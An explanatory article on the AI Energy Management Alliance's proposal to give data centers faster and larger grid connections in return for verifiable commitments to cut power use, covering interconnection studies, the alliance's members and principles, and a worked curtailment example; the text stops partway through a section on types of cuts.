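# The AI Energy Management Alliance's proposal: faster grid connections for data centers that can cut their power use

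## Why a large data center waits years for a grid connection

The AI Energy Management Alliance is a US industry coalition that asks regulators and electric utilities to connect data centers sooner and with larger connections if the operators commit to drawing less power when the grid is short of electricity. Emerald AI, a startup whose software adjusts the power use of data centers, launched it with Google and the chipmaker Nvidia on 16 September 2026. According to Harder (2026), in *Tech giants launch flexible-power coalition for data centers*, the industry has long treated data centers as giant round-the-clock users, and the alliance wants to change the rules so that facilities that can reliably cut their demand connect faster and perhaps skip some costly grid upgrades.

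US electricity demand was roughly flat for years until a wave of data center development began around 2024, according to *Data Centers and the US Grid*, a collection of trade reporting by Utility Dive. *Historical and Modern Large Loads*, a white paper from ESIG, an association of grid engineers, compares one new facility's consumption to a small city's. The industry calls such customers large loads, but the threshold varies. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power, suggested a peak demand of 50 megawatts (MW) at a single site on high-voltage lines in its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in the central states, sets its threshold as low as 10 MW on lower-voltage lines. Two grid-technology groups told FERC that a developer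 can build a data center in one to two years, but the lines to serve it often take much longer.

### From application to switch-on

Interconnection is the process of applying for, studying, building and energizing a grid connection. It starts when the developer files a request with the utility that owns the nearby wires, stating the site, the number of megawatts needed and the date they are needed. Engineers then add the new load to a computer model of the grid and check for problems such as a line carrying more than its rating or voltage dropping too low. They run the model with everything working and again with a line or a power plant out of service, because the grid has to keep working through such failures. For customers on high-voltage lines, the regional grid operator, which runs transmission and the power market over a wide area, usually checks the effects on the wider grid.

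The study produces a list of construction work with estimated costs and dates. Some of this work is the customer's own link to the grid, typically a substation at the site and the line leading to it. The rest is network upgrades, meaning new or stronger equipment elsewhere on the shared grid. The developer then signs agreements and puts up money, the utility orders equipment and builds, and engineers test the connection and switch it on.

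Construction tends to take longest. *Speed to Power* (Kahrl and Frick, 2026), a review of connection bottlenecks for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, cites estimates from the American Transmission Company, a Midwestern transmission utility. The company expects planning and studies to take 6 to 18 months and construction that requires a line extension to take another 18 to 60 months, for a total of two to six and a half years.

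Faster studies can shorten the wait only so far. FERC has suggested to PJM, the grid operator for a region of 13 states from the Mid-Atlantic to the Midwest, that a study should take no more than 60 to 90 days. That limit would cut at most 16 months from the American Transmission Company's schedule and would not shorten construction. PJM's own proposal is a one-year review of large loads and power plants together, as Howland (2026) reported in November in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. Shortages of equipment and skilled labor add to the delay. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, found that these shortages threaten even projects backed by big technology companies.

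### Planning for the worst hour

Large customers typically take firm service, which the utility plans to have available in every hour of the year. Under Kahrl and Frick's definition, the utility works out how much generation, transmission and distribution capacity the new load needs in all hours, builds what is missing, and charges the cost to all customers or to the new one. In practice, planners size that capacity for a few hours, such as the hottest afternoon or the coldest morning, and assume that the new customer will draw its full load then.

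Suppose a substation can carry 300 MW, and the town it serves uses 150 MW on average and 260 MW at its summer peak. A 100 MW data center would raise the peak to 360 MW, 60 MW over the limit, and the study would show that the substation needs another transformer. In an average hour, though, the total would be only 250 MW. If the data center reliably cut its power use whenever the town used more than 200 MW, with a cut of 60 MW at the summer peak, the existing equipment would be enough.

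*Power Access for AI*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, traces the assumption that a large customer will draw its full power to the years before gigawatt-scale customers, when planners assumed that no large user could adjust its demand. Arushi Sharma Frank, who wrote the commentary, also says that studies treat a site's own generators and batteries as additional worst-case burdens on the grid, even though they could offset the computing load. Sharma Frank advises Emerald AI and so has a stake in this argument. But FERC heard similar complaints from others, including the policy group ClearPath and the economist Lynne Kiesling, and made a preliminary finding that PJM's study rules lack provisions for customers who are willing and able to limit their draw.

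Sharma Frank grants that planners have a reason to be cautious. They cannot verify how a data center will actually run, and they lack a full set of tools to make it run as modeled. If they skip the transformer because the operator promises to cut its power use, and the operator breaks that promise on the hottest day, the whole town is affected.

The alternative to firm service is non-firm service, which the grid operator or utility may reduce under stated conditions. A required reduction is called a curtailment. Power plant owners have long had a similar choice. Under FERC's standard procedures, they can accept "as available" access to the transmission system in return for lower connection costs and possibly an earlier start. Kahrl and Frick write that large loads have not had that choice.

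Demand response is an older arrangement in which a utility or grid operator pays customers, or requires them, to use less power when the grid is stressed. This alone does little to shorten the wait for a grid connection. A factory that joins such a program commonly has firm service already, so the utility has built for its full draw. Non-firm service saves construction time because planners may completely exclude customers who request it from the load forecasts they use for lines and power plants.

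### What "50% utilized" means

In *Data centers can be good citizens*, Sivaram (2026) applies the substation argument to the whole country. Utilities need enough capacity for the moment of highest demand, much of it sits idle the rest of the time, and the grid is "only 50% utilized on average." Varun Sivaram is Emerald AI's chief executive, and the figure is the alliance's own. Utilization is average demand over the year divided by the capacity available to meet it. A system with 100 gigawatts (GW, or 100,000 MW) of capacity and an average demand of 50 GW is 50% utilized, even if demand reaches 90 GW on a few afternoons. Sivaram does not specify the denominator, and the percentage depends on whether it is the capacity of the power plants, the rating of the lines or the year's peak demand.

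The ratio is evidence that a customer who avoids the hours of highest demand can use existing equipment in many of the other hours. But not all of the unused half of the grid is available. Some plants are held in reserve in case others break down, and some lines keep room to take over from one that fails. Operators use the mild months for maintenance, and solar farms cannot run at night. A particular substation may also be full, whatever the national average. Estimating how many gigawatts of data centers the grid could accommodate this way (Sivaram claims 100) takes a separate calculation.

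### Short of wires, short of power plants

Two shortages can cause the wait, and a data center may face either or both. The first is a shortage of capacity in the lines, substations and transformers between the power plants and the site. AES Ohio, a utility in PJM, forecasts more than 6.3 GW of new load by 2032, which would nearly triple its current peak demand. Buckeye, an Ohio power cooperative, told FERC that about 10 GW of load growth in the Virginia utility Dominion's zone, largely from data centers, had resulted in roughly $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM.

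A cut in demand relieves an overloaded line or transformer only if it happens downstream of the bottleneck. A data center 50 miles away on another line can't help. The cut may also be needed at short notice, even on a mild day in April, if a line trips and the load on a neighboring line has to fall within minutes or less. Every new site also needs its own link to the grid, however flexible the customer is.

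Power supply is also short. A region needs enough power plants and other resources to meet its peak demand with a margin, a test engineers call resource adequacy. PJM forecast that its peak would grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 GW of that, and a January 2026 revision lowered the 2030 figure by less than 1 GW. New plants must also wait in a queue to connect. S&P Global (2026) counted 1,740 GW of proposed generation in it in June, with natural gas up nearly 68% in a year. Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026) cites a Berkeley Lab finding that developers completed only 13% of what entered the queues between 2000 and 2020. Kahrl and Frick caution that in some places the queue for new plants may delay data centers more than anything in the process for connecting large loads.

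Location matters much less here. A cut almost anywhere in the region helps, as long as the lines can carry the freed power to where it is needed. The hours when cuts are needed are easier to predict, because they come with heat waves and cold snaps, but they can last a long time and recur for days. If a data center reliably cuts its demand by a gigawatt at the regional peak, the region needs one gigawatt less generating capacity by that date, plus that gigawatt's share of the reserve margin. Existing plants must still burn more fuel in other hours to serve the data center.

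ESIG's *Grid Integration of Large Loads* lists two separate benefits of flexibility: it can let a large load connect before transmission upgrades are complete, and it can support resource adequacy. A single commitment to cut power use may not provide both. In the substation example, cutting use on August afternoons relieves the transformer, but if the region runs short of power on January mornings, its grid operator needs a different commitment from the same customer. When FERC approved a non-firm service for large loads in SPP in June 2026, it cited delays in both securing power supply and completing network upgrades.

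### Queues and waiting times

Sivaram writes that a new US data center can wait "a decade or more" for a connection, but better-documented figures are shorter. CSIS's *Large Load Reform* puts the wait at as long as seven years in some regions, close to the upper end of the American Transmission Company's schedule. Waits of a decade may occur somewhere, but Sivaram doesn't say where. Comparing waits nationally is difficult because, as researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) point out, the country has no standardized approach to managing queues for large loads.

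The size of the queues is easier to establish than the length of the wait. Requests to connect large loads in Texas totaled 438 GW by June 2026, almost 90% of it for data centers (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*). The record peak demand for ERCOT, the grid operator for most of the state, is 91.1 GW, set in July 2026. At Oncor, the utility that serves Dallas, Kahrl and Frick counted more than 180 GW of requests in May. According to Nexithon Technologies, that queue had reached 312 GW by the end of September, including 293 GW for data centers. Oncor's system has never carried more than 33.3 GW.

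Requests on this scale cannot all represent real projects. Requesting a connection costs little compared with building a data center, and a developer who has not chosen a site can submit requests in several places at once. In 2026, when Texas began to sort large customers before studying them, Oncor put forward 45 GW, of which 10 GW was already running. The rest of the classification depends on an audit in December. Georgia Power's figure of more than 15 GW, which Kahrl and Frick give for April, is firmer because it covers only customers who have committed to take service.

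Speculative requests for grid connections lengthen the wait for projects that will be built. Commenters told FERC that these requests take up engineers' time, distort load forecasts and make study results for other customers inaccurate. If a study includes a project that is never built, it may call for an unnecessary power line.

### Who decides what

A developer starts with the utility, which in many places handles most of the connection process. In PJM, the companies that own the wires receive connection requests, study them under their own procedures, and plan the local upgrades. PJM then checks that those upgrades don't harm the wider system. It also plans regional lines, runs the power market, and oversees resource adequacy. The division of work differs elsewhere. In the Midwest, a 10 MW customer on low-voltage lines may need studies from two companies, one that owns the distribution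 wires and one that owns the transmission wires, before the grid operator sees the results.

State utility commissions regulate retail electricity sales. Most large loads buy power as retail customers, often on terms the state oversees, and states decide which companies may sell to them. States also have authority over where data centers are built, and over power plants and local distribution lines.

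FERC's authority covers the high-voltage grid. In its June 2026 order to PJM, the commission claimed exclusive jurisdiction over how grid operators and transmission owners study the transmission service a large load requires, reasoning that those studies determine which upgrades are paid for through transmission rates. It said it did not intend to intrude on retail service. Texas is largely outside FERC's authority because wholesale sales inside ERCOT do not count as interstate commerce. Elsewhere, a data center may need both federal and state permission for the same flexibility, because FERC can require a grid operator to offer non-firm transmission service, but the state regulates the retail contract under which the data center buys its power.

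## What the alliance is and what it asked of regulators and utilities

Many bodies share authority over grid connections. According to Harder, the alliance plans to lobby federal and state regulators, regional grid operators and individual utilities. *Google and Nvidia launch alliance for flexible data centres* (Stan, 2026) lists 18 launch partners from the launch release, in addition to the three founders. The best known are the AI developer Anthropic, the utility National Grid, and the power companies AES, Constellation, NRG and RWE. The chipmaker Analog Devices, the policy group ClearPath and the investment firm Generate Capital also joined, as did nine more specialized companies: Calibrant Energy, Camus, Encoord, Fluence, GridUnity, PassKey, Splight, Verrus and Voltus.

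Published counts of the alliance's members differ. Sivaram counts 18 member companies, probably leaving out the founders, since founders and partners together total 21. Harder gives 20 companies and organizations, a figure that may date from a press call two days before the launch.

Some of the parties the alliance needs are missing from the list. *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance* (Parker, 2026) describes a coalition that includes utilities and regional grid operators, but none of the 21 names is a regional grid operator, and only National Grid and AES run utilities. The list also omits Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, which build data centers on a scale similar to Google's, and consumer advocates, who often oppose utilities and large customers in disputes over electricity rates.

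### A demand-response lobby with a new purpose

The alliance is technically a relaunch of the Advanced Energy Management Alliance, which demand-response companies founded in 2014. These companies sign up factories, stores and office buildings that can use less power on request, then sell the combined reduction to a utility or grid operator and share the proceeds. They can do business only where the rules let reduced demand earn money as a power plant does, so they had good reason to lobby together.

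According to Electricity Forum's *Demand response providers launch new organization*, the group originally argued that demand response lowers costs for consumers, eases stress on the grid, and can provide several services that grid operators otherwise buy from power plants. These include capacity, which is a promise to be available at peak demand, and ancillary services, which are short-notice adjustments that keep the system stable. The founders wanted regulators to adopt rules that paid for these services, and they wanted the industry to argue for such rules together. The Advanced Energy Management Alliance described its work as advocating policies to "empower and compensate" customers who manage their energy use. Its members included customers as well as providers, and its committees worked at the federal, regional and state levels.

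Sivaram told reporters that the group had become largely inactive by 2026. Frank Lacey, described as an energy policy veteran in Heatmap's *AI Heavyweights Team Up to Promote Demand Flexibility* (2026), is now its executive director. Asked why the industry needed another trade association, Sivaram said this is the only one "laser focused on flexible AI data centers."

The alliance shares its predecessor's initials but has a different purpose. The old group represented customers who already had a grid connection and wanted to be paid for using less power, while the new one represents companies that want a connection in return for using less. Higher payments for demand response would not get them connected, so the alliance has to change the rules for how planners study new customers, rather than the market rules its predecessor worked on.

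### What the members stand to gain

Emerald AI has the most direct interest. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes its software as a way to ease grid strain, shorten waits for a connection and avoid high prices at peak hours. In Blum (2026), Sivaram explains that the software can also use a site's battery or backup generator. A data center that already has firm service has only a modest reason to buy such a product, but every developer waiting for power would have a strong reason if regulators offered faster connections to sites that can prove their flexibility.

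The founders also have financial ties to one another. Emerald AI's early backers included Nvidia and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and Nvidia began deploying the startup's technology in the fall of 2025. In February 2026, Axios reported that Emerald AI was raising $25 million at a valuation of about $250 million. Nvidia has a much larger financial interest in faster grid connections, because customers who can't get power for a data center have little use for more of its chips.

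Google and Anthropic want computing capacity sooner. Google has spent years making its own demand adjustable and says it can reduce about 1 GW under utility agreements, so a rule that rewards flexibility would favor it over competitors who start later. Bonner (2026), in *Google signs 100MW distributed energy resource VPP agreement with Voltus for PJM*, reports a further three-year deal between Google and Voltus, another alliance member. Voltus runs virtual power plants, which coordinate batteries, generators and adjustable demand at many separate sites. Any of the 100 MW that comes from sites far from Google's data centers can help PJM meet its regional peak, but it can't relieve an overloaded substation next to a data center.

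Utilities have mixed incentives. A flexible data center buys a lot of electricity delivered over equipment the utility already owns, and Sivaram argues that revenue from such "anchor customers" could fund upgrades and hold down everyone else's rates. But investor-owned utilities in the United States earn a regulated return on the capital they invest, so a utility that avoids building a new line also gives up the profit on it. National Grid has shown early interest, running a trial in London with Emerald AI, Nvidia and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI).

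Power producers would sell more electricity in ordinary hours if data centers connected sooner, and some could build generation at or near the sites. But plants often earn their best prices when supply is tight, and flexible demand would lower those prices. Several producers had evidently decided before the launch that flexible data centers were in their interest. In March, NVIDIA (2026) announced that it and Emerald AI were working with AES, Constellation, Invenergy, NextEra Energy, Nscale Energy & Power and Vistra on AI facilities that could connect faster and support the grid. Of these six companies, only AES and Constellation are listed as launch partners.

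Most of the smaller members sell something that a flexible data center or its utility would need. Fluence makes battery systems. Calibrant Energy provides energy equipment at customers' sites, and in November it closed a $145 million debt facility that will partly pay for batteries for a large data center customer in PJM, according to POWER Magazine's *Calibrant Energy Secures $145 Million in Project Financing* (2026). Camus, Encoord, GridUnity and Splight sell software for planning or running the grid. ClearPath, however, has no product to sell, and it had complained to FERC about PJM's study rules before the alliance launched.

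Nearly all the alliance's members benefit if data centers connect sooner, and few would bear the consequences if a data center failed to cut its power use on the hottest or coldest day of the year. These interests matter for the details of the proposal, but they don't show that it is wrong. Abraham Silverman, a former general counsel of New Jersey's utility board who is not part of the alliance, told Heatmap that effective flexibility would save consumers an enormous amount, because the hottest or coldest day creates the need for an extra power line.

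### A faster and larger connection

On behalf of the alliance, Sivaram asks governors, regulators and federal policymakers to offer a faster and larger grid connection to data centers that commit to flexibility. Governors are relevant because they appoint the utility commissioners in many states.

The substation example from the previous section shows why the connection can be both faster and larger. At the town's peak, the substation has room for only 40 MW of firm service. A developer who agrees to drop to 40 MW in those hours can have the full 100 MW now, without waiting for another transformer.

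Sivaram told reporters that a facility should qualify only if its ability to cut demand is "verifiable and enforceable." To verify that ability, the utility would ideally test the facility before connecting it and check meter readings afterward. To enforce the cuts, the utility needs a remedy when the facility fails to make them, such as a financial penalty or equipment to disconnect the site. The alliance has good reason to accept both requirements, since a promise without them would do little to persuade cautious planners.

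Sivaram also argues that the alternative is worse. Developers who can't get grid power are already building campuses with their own generation, and he writes that these private systems raise costs for everyone because they compete with the public grid for turbines and transformers. This argument has some merit for a campus that runs on its own gas plant all year, but it supports the alliance's proposal less clearly, because the alliance also counts on-site generation as a form of flexibility. A data center that buys turbines to get off the grid at peak hours competes for the same equipment.

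### Technology-neutral and performance-based

Parker describes the alliance's approach as technology-neutral and performance-based. A data center could cut its draw from the grid by any means, whether pausing or moving computing jobs, discharging a battery, or starting a generator, and the utility would judge the result. Parker lists four things to measure: how fast the facility responds, how long it can sustain the response, how predictable it is, and how it behaves in an emergency.

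A rule that required a battery of a certain size would be neither technology-neutral nor performance-based. It would be easy to inspect, but it would exclude a cheaper site that could pause half its computing, and it would accept a site whose battery was empty when the utility requested a cut. A performance-based rule would require the reading at the grid meter to fall to 40 MW within, say, ten minutes and stay there for four hours.

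A technology-neutral connection rule also suits a coalition whose members sell rival products. Fluence, which sells batteries, and Emerald AI, which sells software, would be unlikely to agree on a rule that favored either one. The drawback is that such a rule treats a diesel generator and a battery alike if they give the grid the same relief, even though only the generator pollutes the air nearby. The rule leaves that pollution to environmental permits.

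### The four principles

Nvidia's announcement lists four principles, each in a sentence or so. The first calls for utilities and data centers to define obligations for ride-through, curtailment and contingency response before a facility connects. Ride-through means staying connected during a brief disturbance. When the voltage dips for a fraction of a second, a data center's protective equipment may switch the whole site to batteries or generators. If several large sites do this together, the grid loses hundreds of megawatts of demand at once, and its voltage and frequency can jump. Curtailment means cutting power use, usually during shortages that operators can foresee. Contingency response means cutting it quickly after a sudden failure, such as the loss of a line. A data center's equipment therefore has to distinguish disturbances in which it must keep drawing power from those in which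 it must quickly stop.

Timing is important to this principle because a planner can model the site at 40 MW in the peak hour only if the obligation exists when the study begins. The developer also needs to know the terms while it can still choose power supplies and batteries to meet them, and before it borrows against the facility's expected output. Regulators are already working on part of this. In November, NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, and PJM each sent FERC proposals on reliability requirements for large computing loads, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). Data centers may therefore face stricter technical requirements whether or not they get a faster connection in return.

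The second principle is standardization of technical requirements, performance metrics and the sharing of operating data. Trabish (2026), in *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed*, found in June that data center companies and utilities both wanted a deal but were still looking for common operating guidelines. Without common guidelines, a developer with sites in several states may have to negotiate a separate definition of flexibility in each one.

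EPRI, a research institute that works with utilities, is developing one possible common language for describing how flexible a large load is. EPRI's *Data Center Flexible Load Initiative (DCFlex)* presents this technology-neutral system, called Flex MOSAIC. According to Construction Dive, it classifies data centers by how much notice they need, how long and how often they can respond, and how much and how quickly they can cut their power use. EPRI considers classes D and E the most valuable because data centers in those classes can relieve local overloads or drops in voltage. A utility could use the class as a quick first judgment, much as a lender uses a credit rating, but it would still have to study the particular site, since a four-hour response is of little use on a line that stays overloaded for ten hours.

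Data sharing would mean showing the utility how much power the data center is drawing in real time, and probably a forecast of how much it could cut over the next few hours. Operators may resist, because detailed power data can reveal how busy their computers are. The announcement doesn't specify which data operators would share or who could see it.

The third principle offers "faster, risk-adjusted pathways" to customers whose flexibility commitments are credible and verifiable. Parker doesn't define "risk-adjusted," but it most naturally means that the speed and size of the connection would depend on how likely the customer is to cut power as promised and how much harm a failure would do. A 100 MW site with a tested battery and a switch controlled by the utility might get its full capacity at once, while one that relied on new software might start at 60 MW and get more after a summer of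 successful cuts. Such a system can remain technology-neutral as long as the utility judges customers by test results rather than type of equipment, but methods with a long operating record would start with an advantage.

Finally, the alliance wants regulators to allocate connection costs according to each customer's effects on the system, including benefits such as avoided upgrades. In the substation example, the flexible data center would not pay for a transformer that its commitment made unnecessary. By the same logic, an inflexible customer would pay for the transformer it needs.

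Two parts of this principle could cause more disagreement. To credit a customer for an avoided upgrade, the utility must estimate what it would otherwise have built, and the customer has an incentive to argue for a high estimate. The principle also lists "improved ramping capability" as a benefit. Ramping is a change in output or demand over minutes or hours, which the grid needs when, for instance, solar power fades in the evening. A data center that lowered its demand at that time would partly replace the need for a fast-starting power plant. If it received a credit for this against its connection costs, other customers could pay more of the cost of the shared grid, and regulators would have to decide whether the service was worth the extra cost.

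### What the launch texts leave open

The principles contain no numbers. The launch texts don't specify how many hours a year a data center would have to cut its demand, by how many megawatts, with how much notice, or what it would pay if it failed. Sivaram says the existing grid could take another 100 GW if data centers were "just moderately flexible," but he doesn't define "moderately."

These terms determine what the bargain is worth to each side. If two developers each want 100 MW from the crowded substation, one might offer to cut 10 MW for up to 20 hours a year, and the other up to 60 MW for up to 300 hours. Both could call themselves flexible, but only the larger offer avoids the new transformer, provided that the town's high-demand hours don't exceed 300 a year. The data center making the smaller offer would give up at most 200 megawatt-hours a year, about 0.02% of what it would use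 at full load. The other would give up as much as 18,000 megawatt-hours, or about 2%.

The texts also leave the order of the queue unclear. A flexible customer might connect sooner because it needs less construction, and an earlier applicant waiting for a new line would then lose nothing. But "faster pathways" could also mean that engineers study flexible customers first, or that those customers take spare capacity an earlier applicant had expected to use. A factory that has waited four years and can't interrupt its production would have grounds to object.

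The announcement also leaves open how long the obligation would last. A data center might accept curtailment only until the utility finishes the upgrades and then switch to firm service, or it might stay flexible permanently. A temporary arrangement would connect the data center sooner, but the utility would still have to build the same equipment, so the savings would be much smaller than under a permanent one. The announcement allows for both by referring to upgrades that flexibility could "avoid or defer."

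This vagueness is defensible because the right number of hours depends on the local grid, and a single national figure would be wrong in most places. The alliance could still have proposed a minimum standard or a model contract, and Parker does list "technical and operational approaches" among the things the members will develop together.

By early December the alliance had apparently published nothing of that kind, and it seems to have made no regulatory filings and announced no new members since the launch. In November, without waiting for the alliance, the grid operators sent FERC their proposals for connecting large loads, some of which deal with load flexibility, as Howland reported. If the alliance wants to influence those rules, it will now have to comment on specific tariff language, which must specify the hours, megawatts and penalties.

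## How a conditional grid connection works, step by step

A conditional connection lets a data center draw power before the utility has finished every upgrade, provided that the data center cuts its use when required. There is no standard procedure for granting one yet. In *Leveraging Large Load Flexibility to Facilitate Access to Power While Protecting Customers*, a policy brief for Duke University's Nicholas Institute, Walsh, Farmer and colleagues (2026) wrote that they knew of no state or utility with a working framework that made full use of commitments to cut power use. But the proposals and early programs share most of their steps, and an invented example shows how these fit together.

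Suppose a local grid can carry 1,000 MW into an area, even with its most important line out of service. Existing customers there use 900 MW at the peak, and a developer applies to connect a 300 MW data center. Peak demand would reach 1,200 MW, 200 MW more than the grid can carry. The request therefore fails the study for firm service, and the developer has to wait for upgrades.

### Declaring a firm and a flexible part

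To avoid the wait, the developer splits the request in two. It asks for 100 MW of firm service, which is all that is available at peak demand, and offers to stop drawing the other 200 MW whenever the grid is short of capacity.

A developer rarely knows in advance where that line falls. In *Flexible Data Centers*, Brancucci, Cutler and colleagues (2025) report that developers can see little information on spare transmission capacity, which varied widely among the sites they studied even though all were within about 125 miles of one another. The developer may have to state what it could give up, then settle the line after the study. EPRI's *DCFlex Flex MOSAIC™ Framework* (2026) suggests using its flexibility classes to start that discussion during the application.

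Many early tariffs for flexible customers offer only entirely firm or entirely non-firm service, with no split between the two, according to Latitude Media's *A Google-backed blueprint for FERC's data center fast lane*. An entirely non-firm contract would let the utility cut this data center to zero, although the local bottleneck never requires a cut of more than 200 MW. The developer would then have to buy backup for the other 100 MW of computing.

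The region's power plants must also be able to supply the firm 100 MW. If they have no capacity to spare, the developer may have to contract for new supply itself, which the industry calls bring-your-own capacity. Brancucci and colleagues assumed that developers would have to do this at every site they studied in PJM.

### Studying every hour of the year

For a firm request, the planner can focus on the few worst hours, with the data center at full draw. A conditional request takes more work because the planner has to model the site at 100 MW when the grid is under stress and 300 MW otherwise, and determine how many hours of stress there are.

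Brancucci and colleagues did such a study for six sites on the real network of one PJM utility. Google paid for the research and reviewed it before publication, and two of the firms that did the work, Camus and encoord, later joined the alliance. The researchers simulated every hour of a year with a 500 MW data center at one site at a time. Software first calculated the cheapest way to run the power plants. It then removed each generator, high-voltage line and large transformer in turn and checked whether the rest of the grid could cope. Where it couldn't, the researchers added a limit to the model and ran it again. This produced a list of the hours in which the grid could not deliver the full 500 MW, with the shortfall in each.

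Two of the six sites had no transmission shortfall. The other four had room for 154 to 326 MW of firm service, and the data center would have had to cut its draw during 7 to 35 hours of the year. These results come from one utility's territory, and the researchers caution that other sites may need more cuts.

The hour that sets the limit is sometimes far from the summer peak, so a study of only August afternoons can miss it. In the grid simulated in *N-1 Security constrained Hosting Capacity Assessment for Ultra Large-scale Data Center* (2026), that hour was 8 p.m. on November 7, when losing a single grid element would have left too little capacity for a multi-gigawatt data center. At one of the two locations, postponing batch jobs lowered the site's draw in that hour from 3,976 to 3,193 MW, so a larger facility could fit under the same limit.

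The planner also has to decide how far to trust the promised cut. Walsh and colleagues accept that a study might include a case in which the data center fails to respond, just as it includes cases in which a line or power plant fails. They object to the usual practice of assuming that the data center never responds. The choice matters in the example because if the data center didn't cut its power use at the peak, the grid would have to carry 1,200 MW when it can safely carry only 1,000.

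### Calculating the curtailment rate

With the hourly results, the planner can calculate how much energy the data center would have to forgo from the grid. Let L(t) be existing load in hour t, D the size of the new load, and C the capacity of the local grid, all in megawatts. Then:

Curtailed energy = sum over all hours of max(0, L(t) + D − C)

Curtailment rate = curtailed energy ÷ (8,760 × D)

The "max" means that an hour counts only if total demand would exceed the grid's capacity. Here D is 300 MW and C is 1,000 MW, so the data center has to cut its use whenever existing load passes 700 MW. If existing load is 780 MW, the cut is 80 MW. At the 900 MW peak, the cut is 200 MW, which is all of the data center's flexible load.

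Suppose existing load exceeds 700 MW in 150 hours of the year, by 80 MW on average. The data center must then cut its use by 150 × 80 = 12,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) over the year. At full load it would use 8,760 × 300 = 2,628,000 MWh, so the curtailment rate is about 0.46%. If the rate is calculated on the flexible 200 MW alone, it is 0.68%. Published rates are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

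The formula is based on the data center always drawing its full 300 MW, but real sites usually draw less. In Brancucci and colleagues' study, the 500 MW data center never used more than 435 MW, so its limit could fall by 65 MW before it had to slow computers or start generators.

An obligation can also be demanding even when the rate is low. The 12,000 MWh could come from 40 hours of complete shutdown or from 150 hours of cuts averaging 27%, which require different equipment. Johnson, Blanford and Bistline (2026), in *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom Available*, make the same point about a rate of 0.25%, which could mean a single 22-hour outage or 175 hours of 12.5% cuts. They modeled 50 GW of new load across the country with no new power plants. The new customers lost less than 0.1% of their annual energy, but in 14 of the 16 regions they had to cut more than 90% of their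 draw in at least one hour.

The hypothetical data center has to cut its power use by two-thirds at the peak. According to *Shift or curtail?* (2026), a very large data center can potentially cut about a quarter of its power for several hours by adjusting its computing. For this site that would be 75 MW, slightly less than it needs to cut in an average curtailed hour. At the peak, the remaining 125 MW would have to come from batteries, generators or switching off more computers.

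### Writing the limits into a contract

The contract must first define what triggers a cut. The most precise method is a moving limit. In *Job-Level Workload Allocation for Data Centers Under Flexible Interconnections*, Mishra, Omidi and Almassalkhi (2026) describe a system in which the grid operator sends the site a maximum draw and a controller at the site keeps the meter reading below it. When existing load is 780 MW, the limit for the 300 MW data center is 220 MW. The limit rises again as existing load falls in the evening.

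With simpler triggers, the data center gives up more energy. If the contract required the full 200 MW cut in each of the 150 hours, the site would give up 30,000 MWh, or 1.14%. The utility could also name fixed periods in advance, as California regulators have told utilities to do in a standard offer for customers waiting on upgrades to local distribution lines. A limit of 100 MW from 4 to 8 p.m. every weekday for 13 weeks would cover 260 hours, and the site would give up as much as 52,000 MWh, or nearly 2%. The schedule would protect the grid only if every hour of high demand fell within those periods. But the developer would know it months ahead, and the utility would need no live link to the site.

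EPRI's classes give data centers between five minutes and a day of notice before they have to cut their power use, according to the Uptime Institute (2026). With a day's notice, an operator can reschedule work and charge its batteries. With five minutes, it can rely only on equipment and software that are already standing by.

The other main terms are how deep a cut may be, how long it may last, and how many hours of cuts the utility may call for in a year. Walsh and colleagues propose that states treat a customer as flexible only if it commits to minimum values for all of these. Their example minimums are a cut of at least half the contracted capacity within five to ten minutes, for at least four hours at a time, and in at least 2% of the hours in a year, or about 175. The 300 MW data center's cut of 67% would be deep enough, but the data center would have to be available for cuts for about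 175 hours a year, although it expects only 150.

Meeting the minimum wouldn't guarantee that a site avoids its upgrade. Walsh and colleagues expect a four-hour commitment to cover nearly all system peaks and sudden failures, but at the most constrained site in the PJM study, one shortfall lasted 16 hours. A customer there would have to promise more than the minimum or wait for the line. *Risk-Aware Hosting Capacity Analysis for Flexible Load Interconnection in Distribution Networks* (2026) proposes a method for sizing connections that accounts for how frequent and how severe the cuts would be.

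A yearly cap on hours protects the developer and its lenders but leaves the grid with a risk. Suppose the contract allows 150 hours of cuts and a hot summer brings 190 hours above 700 MW. The utility has no right to request a cut in the last 40 hours, even though the wires are just as overloaded. The planner therefore has to set the cap high enough for a bad year, and the developer has to decide whether it could accept that many hours of cuts. Brancucci and colleagues suggest that a utility could instead give the developer the probabilities of different amounts of curtailment and let it judge the risk.

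The contract may also need to set a minimum time between cuts. In Mishra and colleagues' simulation of a 100 MW site, catching up on delayed computing jobs took longer than falling behind had, so a long cut left the site less able to reduce its power use in the next one. On one simulated day with three cuts, the site without batteries or generators reduced its use by 26.0 MWh and later used 28.7 MWh more than scheduled to catch up. If many sites catch up at once after a shortage, they could cause another, which a contract can prevent by requiring sites to increase their power use gradually.

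### Overloads, sudden failures and supply shortages

The example has one trigger, but a real contract may need several because power cuts can serve different purposes. The table compares these purposes. The figures from Brancucci and colleagues come from simulations of one part of PJM, while Mishra and colleagues assumed theirs for a test.

| Reason for the cut | Notice | Duration | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
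| High demand would overload a local line or transformer | Often hours or a day, from forecasts | Longest event 4 to 16 hours at constrained sites (Brancucci and colleagues) | 3 or 4 events and 7 to 35 hours a year (Brancucci and colleagues) |
| A line or power plant suddenly fails | Minutes or less | 30 minutes to 2 hours (Mishra and colleagues), longer if repairs are slow | Irregular; about twice a week (Mishra and colleagues) |
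| The region runs short of generation | Often a day or more, from weather forecasts | About 8 to 16 hours (Brancucci and colleagues) | 2 or 3 events and about 32 hours a year (Brancucci and colleagues) |

For local wires, the operator can cut demand before anything fails or wait until something does. The 1,000 MW limit in the example is preventive because it keeps demand low enough for the grid to survive the loss of a line. Suppose the same grid can carry 1,250 MW while every line is working. If the operator trusts the data center to drop 200 MW within minutes, it can let total demand reach 1,200 MW and order a cut only if a line fails.

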